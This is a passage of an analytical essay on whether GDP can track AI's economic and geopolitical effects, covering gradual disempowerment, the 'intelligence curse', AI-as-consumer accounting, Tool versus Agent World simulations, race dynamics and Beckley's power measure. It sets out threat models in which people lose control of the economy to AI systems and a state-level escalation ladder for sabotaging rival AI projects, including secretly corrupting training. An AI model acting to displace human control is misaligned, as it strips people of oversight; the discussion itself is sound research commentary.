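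Estimates of the risk of catastrophe would be more useful if they were published separately from GDP, with the reasons for them, and GDP were left as a measure of output. Subtracting the expected cost of catastrophe from GDP each year would make the result depend heavily on uncertain estimates. At $100,000 per person, a one-time risk of 1 percent would cost Americans about $34 trillion, which is more than their annual GDP. If statisticians then raised their estimate of the risk from 1 percent to 2 percent, adjusted GDP would fall by another $34 trillion, even though nothing in the economy had changed.

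## The view that an economy can grow while people lose control of it

People could also lose control of an economy without a disaster interrupting its growth. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its owner asked. Companies, governments and individuals would hand one job after another to AI because it did them better or more cheaply, until people had little say in how anything was run.

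### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument starts from how well markets and governments serve people today. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply it, even though few of them care whether that particular person gets one. The customer has money mainly because someone else pays for her work. Kulveit and colleagues note that household spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP and that workers receive about 60 percent of GDP, so what people want and what they can do drive most of the economy.

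Some of this influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest comes from being needed by companies and governments. A company that treats its workers badly enough loses them, and a government depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underestimate how much people benefit from being needed, because every society so far has needed them.

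AI that could replace people in most jobs would weaken both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little if software can do the work. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to pay for schools. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but autonomous weapons might not. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, they may become too complicated for anyone to challenge without using AI too.

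Competition makes this hard to resist, since a firm that has people check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. People also can't rely on the state to protect them from the economy, because AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

GDP can keep growing while people lose control of the economy. Suppose people buy $70 of every $100 that an economy produces. Output then grows tenfold, to $1,000, while their spending doubles to $140. They are better off than before, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 percent to 14 percent. Companies, governments and AI systems decide how to spend the other $860, for example on more data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities, even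 though the economy looks rich.

The point about GDP is sound, since its definition doesn't require that people choose the output or benefit from it. The claim that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them is more doubtful. Retired people no longer work, yet rich democracies give them pensions and health care, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that human officials, judges and police still enforce pensioners' rights. No society has tested whether votes are enough to protect people once the government no longer needs human officials, judges or police.

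*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another premise, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing may well interrupt it. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Such resistance works best while politicians still depend on voters, which is a reason to expect it early if it comes at all.

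### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Some governments already get most of their income from sources that depend little on their citizens' work. In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy with oil states, many of which have high export earnings but poor populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because it is profitable or because those people can threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason, and they expect AI to weaken both.

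Drago and Laine take their best example from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014, and both spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers, including Oman's, built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could use surveillance and drones to stop a revolt before it started.

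Norway is a counter-example. About 30 percent of its government revenue comes from oil, and its national investment fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the strong democracy and honest civil service it had before it found oil. They also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

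A commenter on *The intelligence curse* objected that Norway differs from a country like the Congo in too many ways to prove that institutions made the difference. That objection is fair, and it also applies to Oman and Equatorial Guinea. But if Drago and Laine are right about institutions, their argument is fairly encouraging for today's democracies, which would already have elections and courts when AI income arrived, as Norway did with oil. The comparison with Norway is weaker on the point that most worries Kulveit and colleagues, because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and ministries, and gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil.

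Sharing out the income, as Norway does, may also make citizens more dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that taxes its citizens needs them to be productive and cooperative, whereas citizens who live on government payments need the government. Redistribution could therefore make up for lost wages and still leave people with less power over the state.

### Is AI a tool or a consumer?

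If AI systems direct a growing share of spending, statisticians will have to decide whether that spending counts as consumption. This question came up in the comments on *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argued in the post that economists are wrong to think of AGI as capital, because it could found companies and do research as ambitious people do. In the comments, he observed that demand and production grow together when a human population grows, and suggested that the same would be true of a growing population of AGIs.

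David Stinson, a commenter interested in macroeconomics, replied that people can engage in final consumption, which means buying things for their own sake and not to make more money later. He asked how an AI would do that. GDP counts only final goods, so the answer affects how much of an AI's spending would be included.

Suppose companies use AI systems to make goods, which households buy for $700 million. The AI systems need $500 million of electricity. If they are tools, the electricity is an intermediate good, and its cost is already part of the price of the goods:

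GDP with AI as a tool = $700 million

Now suppose the law recognises the AI systems as workers. The companies pay them $500 million in wages, and they buy the same electricity for themselves. It has become a final good, so

GDP with AI as a consumer = $700 million + $500 million = $1,200 million

GDP is 71 percent higher, although the economy produces exactly the same goods and the same electricity.

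Byrnes replied that this is "just accounting" and compared it with slavery. Food for enslaved farm workers was presumably an intermediate good, like fuel for a tractor. If a legally different but otherwise equivalent system replaced slavery, the food would become a final good and GDP would jump, though only on paper. Byrnes preferred to ask concrete questions, such as how many AGIs there are and whether they are working on cures for cancer or on something useless to people.

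Stinson thought the purpose of spending mattered for more than how it is recorded in the national accounts. Someone who buys a rocket with her own money, without seeking a profit, is consuming. If every large company announced that it would spend all its money that way, the economy would collapse as banks and bondholders adjusted to the loss of expected profits. He also saw that AI spending is separate from the owners' spending only if AI systems have preferences unconnected with those of their owners.

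As Byrnes rightly says, relabelling electricity changes nothing real, but it can raise GDP by 71 percent, which is a serious problem if GDP is the test of AI. It would also undermine the most obvious check on Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which is whether household consumption keeps up with output. If AI systems counted as consumers, total consumption could rise sharply while people bought no more than before. Treating AI as a tool, as statisticians do now, avoids that error, but GDP can still rise when an economy mostly builds data centres to run more AI. Statistics on consumption by people alone would be useful whether AI is treated as a consumer or a tool.

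The label would matter for another reason if AI systems could be better or worse off. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) does not assume that current systems have welfare, but accepts that evidence that they do would change whose welfare an economy should serve.

### The price of keeping AI as a tool

A society could try to keep control by allowing AI to assist people but not to replace them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth this would cost between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive, but only people do the work. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job and firms can create more of them by buying computers. The two economies produce

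Tool World output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World output = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ω × N))^0.65

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many human workers each agent can match, which Sytsma varied from 1 to 10. Agents also do research, so having more of them raises A faster.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions about the uncertain inputs.

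| 2025 to 2045 | Mean growth, % a year | Median growth, % a year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.68 |

The gap depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power could run. In about 2 percent of the simulations, computing power was so scarce and the agents so inefficient that Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World.

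These results largely follow from the assumptions. Human population growth limits Tool World by design, while Agent World has perfect substitutes for workers, no unemployment or political backlash, and AI that is already safe. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts. Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the lost output if the planner cares little about risk, and 1.2 times if the planner is very cautious. The cautious planner's figure is lower because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few simulations with very fast growth.

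That is a surprisingly low price for giving up an economy more than three times as large. One reason is that most of the extra output arrives late, and Sytsma discounted the future at 8 percent a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for only 21 cents. Another is that the calculation stops in 2045. When Sytsma let the difference in growth continue after that, the price rose to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's GDP.

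Jones's figures from the previous section help to put this in perspective. With GDP per person of $85,000, and $100,000 as the value to each person of avoiding a 1 percent risk of death, the price through 2045 is equivalent to a risk of

1.2 × $85,000 ÷ $100,000 ≈ 1 percentage point

for the cautious planner and about 2.4 points for the other. So if autonomous AI added a few percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, staying in Tool World would be worth the cost. Counting growth after 2045 raises the range to between 2 and 6.5 points. A future in which people survived comfortably but had no say would need a value of its own, and neither Jones nor Sytsma supplies one.

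Sytsma's estimate of what people would give up by keeping AI as a tool also assumes that they would otherwise receive what the agents produce. Sytsma acknowledges that this would be wrong if the returns went mainly to AI systems or if the agents developed interests of their own. In the example where output grows tenfold and people's spending only doubles, GDP would greatly overstate their gain, and keeping AI as a tool would deprive them of much less than Sytsma estimates.

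The model does show why people might hand over control anyway. If agents could start replicating themselves a year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. Any government that wanted to wait would face great pressure from companies and investors, as well as from foreign rivals.

### Could people stay in charge?

People who own companies may still lose control if they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocracy's wealth was tied up in land, while a modern index fund buys into new industries as they grow. But index funds mainly give savers income rather than control, because fund managers usually cast the votes. Many people also own no shares.

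Laws could require human approval for important decisions or forbid AI systems to own assets. Kulveit and colleagues favour such measures but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get round it. For example, an official who must approve a thousand AI decisions a day meets the requirement for human approval but has little control over the decisions.

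In November 2026, AI leaders argued about how much authority to hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. As Castro reported, Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug.

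The dispute shows that people building these systems take the question seriously, though statements by competing executives and anonymous accounts of what employees believe are poor evidence about what will happen. Amodei's distinction is sensible for any single decision, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control just by delegating tasks to AI. A ministry might let one AI system draft its regulations, another check them and a third handle complaints, without anyone deciding that AI should govern.

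People would need a way to measure control to notice its loss in time, but no measure is generally accepted. Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is often no external reference point. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP is a start on measuring AI's share, but it measures the value of computation and doesn't show who decides what to compute. Counting delegated decisions has a similar weakness, because people can delegate a decision and keep control of what matters, as when an autopilot flies an airliner and a pilot can take over. It would be more informative to test whether people can still reverse AI's decisions, and how much they would lose by doing so.

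Even a country that accurately measured how much control its people had might be unable to preserve that control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Amodei has made a similar point about weapons. According to Mills, he said in February 2026 that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.

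## The view that AI matters first as a source of national power

In his remark about autonomous weapons, Amodei treats AI as a source of power over rivals. Unlike income, power is relative. If AI doubled every country's GDP, people everywhere could be richer, but no country would be better able to defeat another. People who see AI first as a source of national power care most about which country gets ahead and by how much.

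The best-known early statement of this view is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AI to be able to do any remote job by about 2027 and to become superintelligent (vastly better than people at nearly everything) about a year later.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years could be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He thought the American-led coalition had a technological lead of about 20 or 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours, and the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31.

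Aschenbrenner thought such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by locating every submarine. Economic growth matters in his argument mainly as a way to make weapons, since automated factories would let the leader outgrow its rivals and build billions of drones. But he also thought the first superintelligent systems might be decisive, perhaps through hacking alone, before anyone deployed them widely. At that point they would have had almost no effect on GDP.

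The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle attributed the one-sided result to advanced weapons combined with serious Iraqi mistakes, so a more competent enemy might have done much better. The coalition had also built its weapons and trained people to use them before the war, while a country with a new superintelligence would at first have mostly weapon designs.

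Aschenbrenner also wanted a long lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could spend six months checking that it could control its AI, but a country two months ahead would not risk the delay. He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because a country could gain too much by breaking it.

A lead gives a country time for safety work, but its companies may not use that time. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, its leading developers could be only weeks apart, and each would still have a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner expected a government project by 2027 or 2028, which could end the race between companies by putting one organisation in charge. Everyone else would then have to trust that organisation. He acknowledged that whoever controlled superintelligence would be tempted to crush opposition, and hoped American institutions would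 resist. People in other countries have less reason to believe that an American lead makes them safer.

### How the forecasts have done

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's forecasts for specific dates, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls were contrary to the security response he had expected. The data-centre boom is heading towards his forecast, quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), that big technology companies would each invest "many hundreds of billions".

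He also predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to check because successful spies don't disclose what they steal. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) projected that Chinese models would match American ones that year. Either theft or good Chinese research could help explain such progress.

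Aschenbrenner's warning that China might outbuild the United States has been less accurate so far. He thought electricity and construction would limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and China builds power stations quickly. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, so chips do seem to be limiting China. Aschenbrenner allowed China "a few years", so he could still be right, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

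### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree that AI could decide the balance of power, but think that openly trying to win the race would provoke an attack. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before joining Meta.

If the United States started a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, it could lose control of the result, which could kill everyone in China, or keep control, which could let it dictate terms to China. Both outcomes threaten China's survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to disable the project before it succeeds, and the United States to do the same to a Chinese project. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

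The attacks could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt its training, which is unpredictable enough that the developers might not notice. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, followed by missiles and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and would not protect it from a bribed employee. To stop such a conflict from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on the steps in advance, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

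People who hold this view also think rivalry makes governments reckless. Officials might accept a greater than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Jones calculated how much risk people would accept in exchange for higher consumption, but a government afraid of its rival might accept a large risk even if it expected no extra consumption.

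*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence promising but doubts it could stop AI progress permanently, and warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, the threat of missiles would be the only deterrent left.

I think the more basic difficulty is knowing when to attack. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but an AI system may become dangerous through a series of small improvements, in a data centre that is also used to answer customers' questions. A government could easily bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Inspections would help, but they require cooperation between governments that are already threatening each other.

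### When expecting a race starts one

Critics of this framing worry that it creates the race it describes. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 10. Racing brings 6 whatever the other does, and holding back while the other races brings 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should hold back too if

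10 × p > 6, or p > 60%

If each government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will hold back, neither races. If speeches about winning the AI race lower that estimate to 50 percent, both race, and each takes the other's decision as proof that it was right. Each then ends up with 6 instead of the 10 it would have had if neither had raced.

If racing alone brought a bigger prize, say 15, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and reassuring speeches would make no difference. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence offers a prize of this kind. Critics can reply that the winner might lose control of its AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues can add that the rival might destroy that AI first. Either possibility could bring the value of racing alone below 10, and trust would then matter again.

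Aschenbrenner wrote that China had yet to "wake up" to AGI, and expected soaring AI revenue and huge computing clusters to change that. An essay urging Americans to win gives Beijing another reason to join the race, though probably a minor one compared with a trillion dollars' worth of data centres. Official policy and speeches by heads of government are also likely to matter much more than an essay.

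### Why GDP is a poor guide to power

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. That share understates how much the project changed the balance of power, because the national accounts value weapons by what they cost.

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, identified another problem. GDP is a gross measure of a country's resources, and much of what a country produces goes on feeding, policing and protecting its own population. Only what is left can be used against rivals. Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 50 million who each produce $30,000. If it costs $1,500 a year to support each person, then

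first country: $2 trillion − $1.5 trillion = $0.5 trillion

second country: $1.5 trillion − $0.075 trillion = $1.425 trillion

The second country has a smaller GDP but nearly three times as much to spare. Since these costs are hard to measure directly, Beckley proposed a simple substitute:

power = GDP × GDP per person

The classic case is nineteenth-century China, which had a larger economy than Britain for most of the century but repeatedly lost to Britain and other foreign powers. In the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1870, China's GDP was 1.9 times Britain's, but British GDP per person was six times China's. On Beckley's measure, Britain was therefore about three times as powerful.

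Beckley tested the measure on disputes and wars involving great powers over the past 200 years. It predicted outcomes more accurately than gross measures such as GDP. When he substituted it for the usual measures in recent studies, it also improved the statistical fit of most of them.

Beckley's measure is still sometimes a poor guide to who wins a war. Maddison's estimates, which are rough for China this early, put Britain and China about level on it in 1850, yet Britain had already won the First Opium War in 1842. The United States scored more than 100,000 times higher than Afghanistan but still withdrew in 2021, leaving the Taliban in power. A government that cares only moderately about a war will use only a small part of its resources, which is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's claim that better technology brings dominance.

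On Beckley's measure, a country's power rises with the square of its GDP if its population stays constant, which gives the geopolitical camp a reason to care about growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises American GDP by 32.4 percent, so American power would rise by about 75 percent if nothing changed elsewhere.

### Counting chips

Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend increasingly on AI chips. A country's influence used to rest on its wealth and population, but capable AI agents would turn capital into labour. The number of agents a country could run would depend on how many chips it had. RAND similarly considers total computing capacity a more important American advantage than benchmark scores. If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times the computing capacity, that country could run seven times as many agents.

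Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives an American share of 78 percent for the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18 percent of the total number of chips, but that its chips are less powerful.

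The table compares this with Beckley's measure and GDP, using International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025. Adjusting GDP for local prices accounts for the lower cost of many things in China, including soldiers.

| Measure | United States relative to China |
|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 1.6 |
| GDP adjusted for local prices | 0.75 |
| Beckley's measure at market exchange rates | 10 |
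| Beckley's measure adjusted for local prices | 2.3 |
| AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 | 7 |

China's GDP is well below that of the United States at market exchange rates, but already above it when adjusted for local prices. Market exchange rates are better for comparing how many imported chips each country could buy, and local prices are better for comparing how many soldiers each could pay. Neither version measures how far ahead the United States is in AI computing.

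Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total capacity, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 10 percent share left out all of these chips, adding the median estimate would raise it to around 15 percent. China would still be far behind, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI also considers smuggling unlikely to close much of the gap.

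A lead in chips could also be fragile, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Chinese invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Both could be right, because Epoch AI's estimate covers effects on the wider economy, but an invasion would clearly hurt China too.

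Chips also have to be put to use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that wide adoption of a technology matters more than leading in it. The type of use matters too, since a data centre that recommends videos adds little to military strength.

National totals also don't show who benefits within a country. In the earlier example of ten earners, one person's AI system doubled average income while the other nine gained nothing, and Beckley's measure would record this as a fourfold rise in power. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so much of the American lead belongs to the shareholders of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the disruption that automation could cause as a threat to political stability, which they want to protect because it makes a country more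 competitive.

Beckley's subtraction may help predict wars, but it would be a terrible goal for a government. It treats the cost of feeding people as a liability, so a ruler who let them go hungry would have more left for the army. In the past this tended to weaken the state, because hungry people make poor workers and soldiers. If AI did the work and the fighting, as Drago and Laine fear, letting people go hungry might no longer have that effect.

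## Would an AI transformation show up as fast GDP growth?

Beckley's formula rates a country as more powerful as its GDP grows, and Nadella's test looks for growth of 10 percent. Both work for AI only if an AI transformation would raise GDP. Machines that did most of the world's work would produce a great deal, but GDP might not grow as fast as their output. Real GDP growth is an average of each product's output growth, weighted by its share of spending. Products that become abundant usually become cheaper too. Unless people buy enough more to make up for the lower price, the weight of these products shrinks as their output grows.

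### Light, electricity and a wonder drug

In the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Tim Harford describes how Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood in the 1990s, and then some sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each with a light meter. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood gives as much light as a modern bulb does in 54 minutes. By the early 1990s, 60 hours of paid work could buy 52 years of that light, about 500,000 times as much.

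Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated that conventional price indices had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800. But light is a small part of what people buy. If it had always taken 1 percent of spending, correcting a thousandfold error over 190 years would add less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. Nordhaus suspected that statisticians had significantly understated growth in wages and output as a whole, which would require large errors in the prices measured for many other products too.

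Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), notes that electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 percent. Printing is not the main source of growth that a monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have predicted, even though Europe went from perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year to millions of printed books within fifty years. Coyle expects AGI's share of GDP to fall in the same way, as spending moves to whatever stays scarce, such as human relationships and handmade things.

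Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, writes in the Gulf Times that "the more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." He imagines that by 2070 AI has led to a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health, and that automated factories make it with cheap fusion power. He thinks the drug would count for almost nothing in world GDP.

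These arguments explain well where spending ends up, but we can learn little from an industry's final share about how much it added to growth along the way. Farming's share fell because a few people could grow enough food for everyone, which freed the rest to make other things. Similarly, if health care took 10 percent of spending and Turner's drug made most of it unnecessary, doctors and nurses could move to other work. Real GDP would rise by about a tenth if statisticians treated the drug as a cheaper way of providing the same care, and by much less if they recorded the drop in hospital care as lost output. Neither figure would include the value of the extra healthy years, which is the strongest part of Turner's case.

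Turner also expects much of AI's work to go into contests where each side's efforts cancel the other's. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to search every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage and their clients get no more justice than before. Low GDP growth would then be accurate, because the extra work produced nothing anyone wanted.

AI's share is also still rising. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computation more than doubled in 2025, so Coyle's comparison with electricity is a prediction about what will happen once that spending levels off.

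### How one change can give four growth rates

The choice of prices matters even when statisticians measure every price correctly. Suppose people spend $1 of every $100 on AI. Within a year the quantity of AI they buy rises twentyfold and its price falls to a twentieth, while everything else stays the same. They still spend $1 on AI and $99 on the rest, so

growth at old prices = (99 + 20) ÷ (99 + 1) − 1 = 19%

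growth at new prices = (99 + 1) ÷ (99 + 0.05) − 1 ≈ 1%

Old prices value the last of the extra AI as highly as people valued AI when it was expensive, although they bought the extra only because it was cheap. New prices make the opposite mistake and treat the original AI as if it had never been worth more than a twentieth of what people paid. American statisticians use the Fisher index, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root:

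Fisher growth = √(1.19 × 1.0096) − 1 ≈ 9.6%

Even that depends on timing. If the price fell steadily and statisticians updated the weights every quarter, the same change would come out as about 3.3 percent.

A twentyfold fall in price is realistic. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, cites estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls ten- to thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a twentyfold fall takes 14 to 16 months. Whether people would want twenty times as much AI is a separate question.

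Computers have already caused a problem like this. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated American growth in 1998 using prices from several years. It was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Computers were more expensive in earlier years, so using older prices gave the growth in computers more weight. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had switched to a chained Fisher index in 1996 to avoid this, and its glossary entry *Fisher index* still describes the same method.

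The switch was sensible, because people in 1998 did not feel 37 percent richer than they had a year earlier. But it means real GDP counts a product's growth mostly while people still spend a lot on it, so a technology can keep improving rapidly and add almost nothing to real GDP growth once people spend little on it.

### Trammell's new good

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025), an economist now at Epoch AI, shows that growth can slow even when machines do all the work and nobody measures anything wrongly. People start with one good, and

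utility = log(quantity of old good) + quantity of new good

so each extra unit of the old good matters less than the one before, while each unit of the new good adds the same amount. Output of the old good grows by 2 percent a year until people have one unit each. A breakthrough then automates all production and makes the new good possible.

For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent. People keep consuming one unit of the old good and put all the extra capacity into the new one, until they have 66 units of it. Then productivity in the new good stops growing, while productivity in the old good starts growing at 100 percent a year. Each time the old good doubles, another unit of it is worth half as much, so people go on spending 1/67 of their budget on it. Measured growth is therefore

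1/67 × 100% + 66/67 × 0% ≈ 1.5%

| Period | GDP growth if the new good never appears | GDP growth with the new good |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 2% | 2% |
| Next 14 years | 30% | 30% |
| After that | 100% | 1.5% |

At the end of the 14 years, people with the new good are far better off, with a utility of 66, compared with log 67, or about 4.2, for people without it. From then on, the old good adds the same amount to utility each year in both economies, yet growth is 1.5 percent in the economy with the new good and 100 percent in the one without it.

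This problem differs from the missing consumer surplus on free chatbots. The new good enters the market at a price just high enough that nobody buys any yet, so the statistics don't omit an initial gain to consumers.

The example is a weaker objection to GDP than it first appears, because the economy with the new good still grows 30 percent a year for 14 years, raising output 67-fold. Anyone watching the statistics would notice that growth. They would miss the later acceleration in output of the old good, but people who already have 66 units of something they like better may not care much about it.

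Trammell (2026) gives a version without the initial boom in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. Food output grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1 percent a year once they are established. As people get used to plentiful food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. They have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus the music. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls further, although people are back where they would have been if nobody had invented them. Real GDP thus depends on the path an economy took as well as on what it now produces.

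Real GDP can diverge from welfare, and can depend on the route an economy takes, because people's spending patterns change as they get richer. If everyone had the same tastes and, at given prices, divided their budget the same way at every income, a perfectly measured real GDP would follow their welfare whatever the route. No real economy meets that condition, since poor people spend a larger share of their income on food than rich people do.

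Trammell suspects that something like this helps explain why growth has been so steady in rich countries. Anyone can now copy the *Canterbury Tales* for free, but readers spend their money on new books. Output of each product may eventually explode, but by then most spending has moved to other products. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) presents a formal model in which a constant flow of new goods produces stable GDP growth without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of output.

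### Is this just an old problem?

Jess Riedel, who commented on the 2025 post, thought the effect it described was basically Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-growing industries to take up a growing share of spending. Riedel rewrote the model so that the second good was available all along, but people didn't want it until they had enough of the first. Growth slowed in the same way, with no new goods and no automation. The slowdown came from the shape of the utility function, so Riedel saw little reason for it to start just as AI arrived, and considered past growth a reasonable guide to future growth. If some people want to build giant computers or explore other galaxies, and don't quickly get enough of either, AGI should still produce rapid real growth.

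Trammell accepted the comparison with Baumol but not the conclusion. Economists who cite Baumol against fast AI growth usually have in mind goods that only people can make, such as handicrafts, and sceptics reply that few such goods exist. In the example, machines make everything and growth still slows. The timing need not be a coincidence, since the technology that automates existing work would probably also lead to new products, which could be hard to produce in quantity.

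Trammell has shown that a technological explosion need not raise GDP growth much, but Riedel is right that his result depends on a particular combination of tastes and productivity. New goods could equally well grow faster than old ones and raise measured growth. Trammell said he would be surprised if the effect of new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation.

### When AI cannot do everything

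GDP growth could also be slow because AI adds little to the quantity of goods produced. A builder who gets unlimited free drawings from AI still needs people to lay the pipes, and if they work no faster than before, the number of new houses barely rises. Low GDP growth would then accurately reflect the small increase in output.

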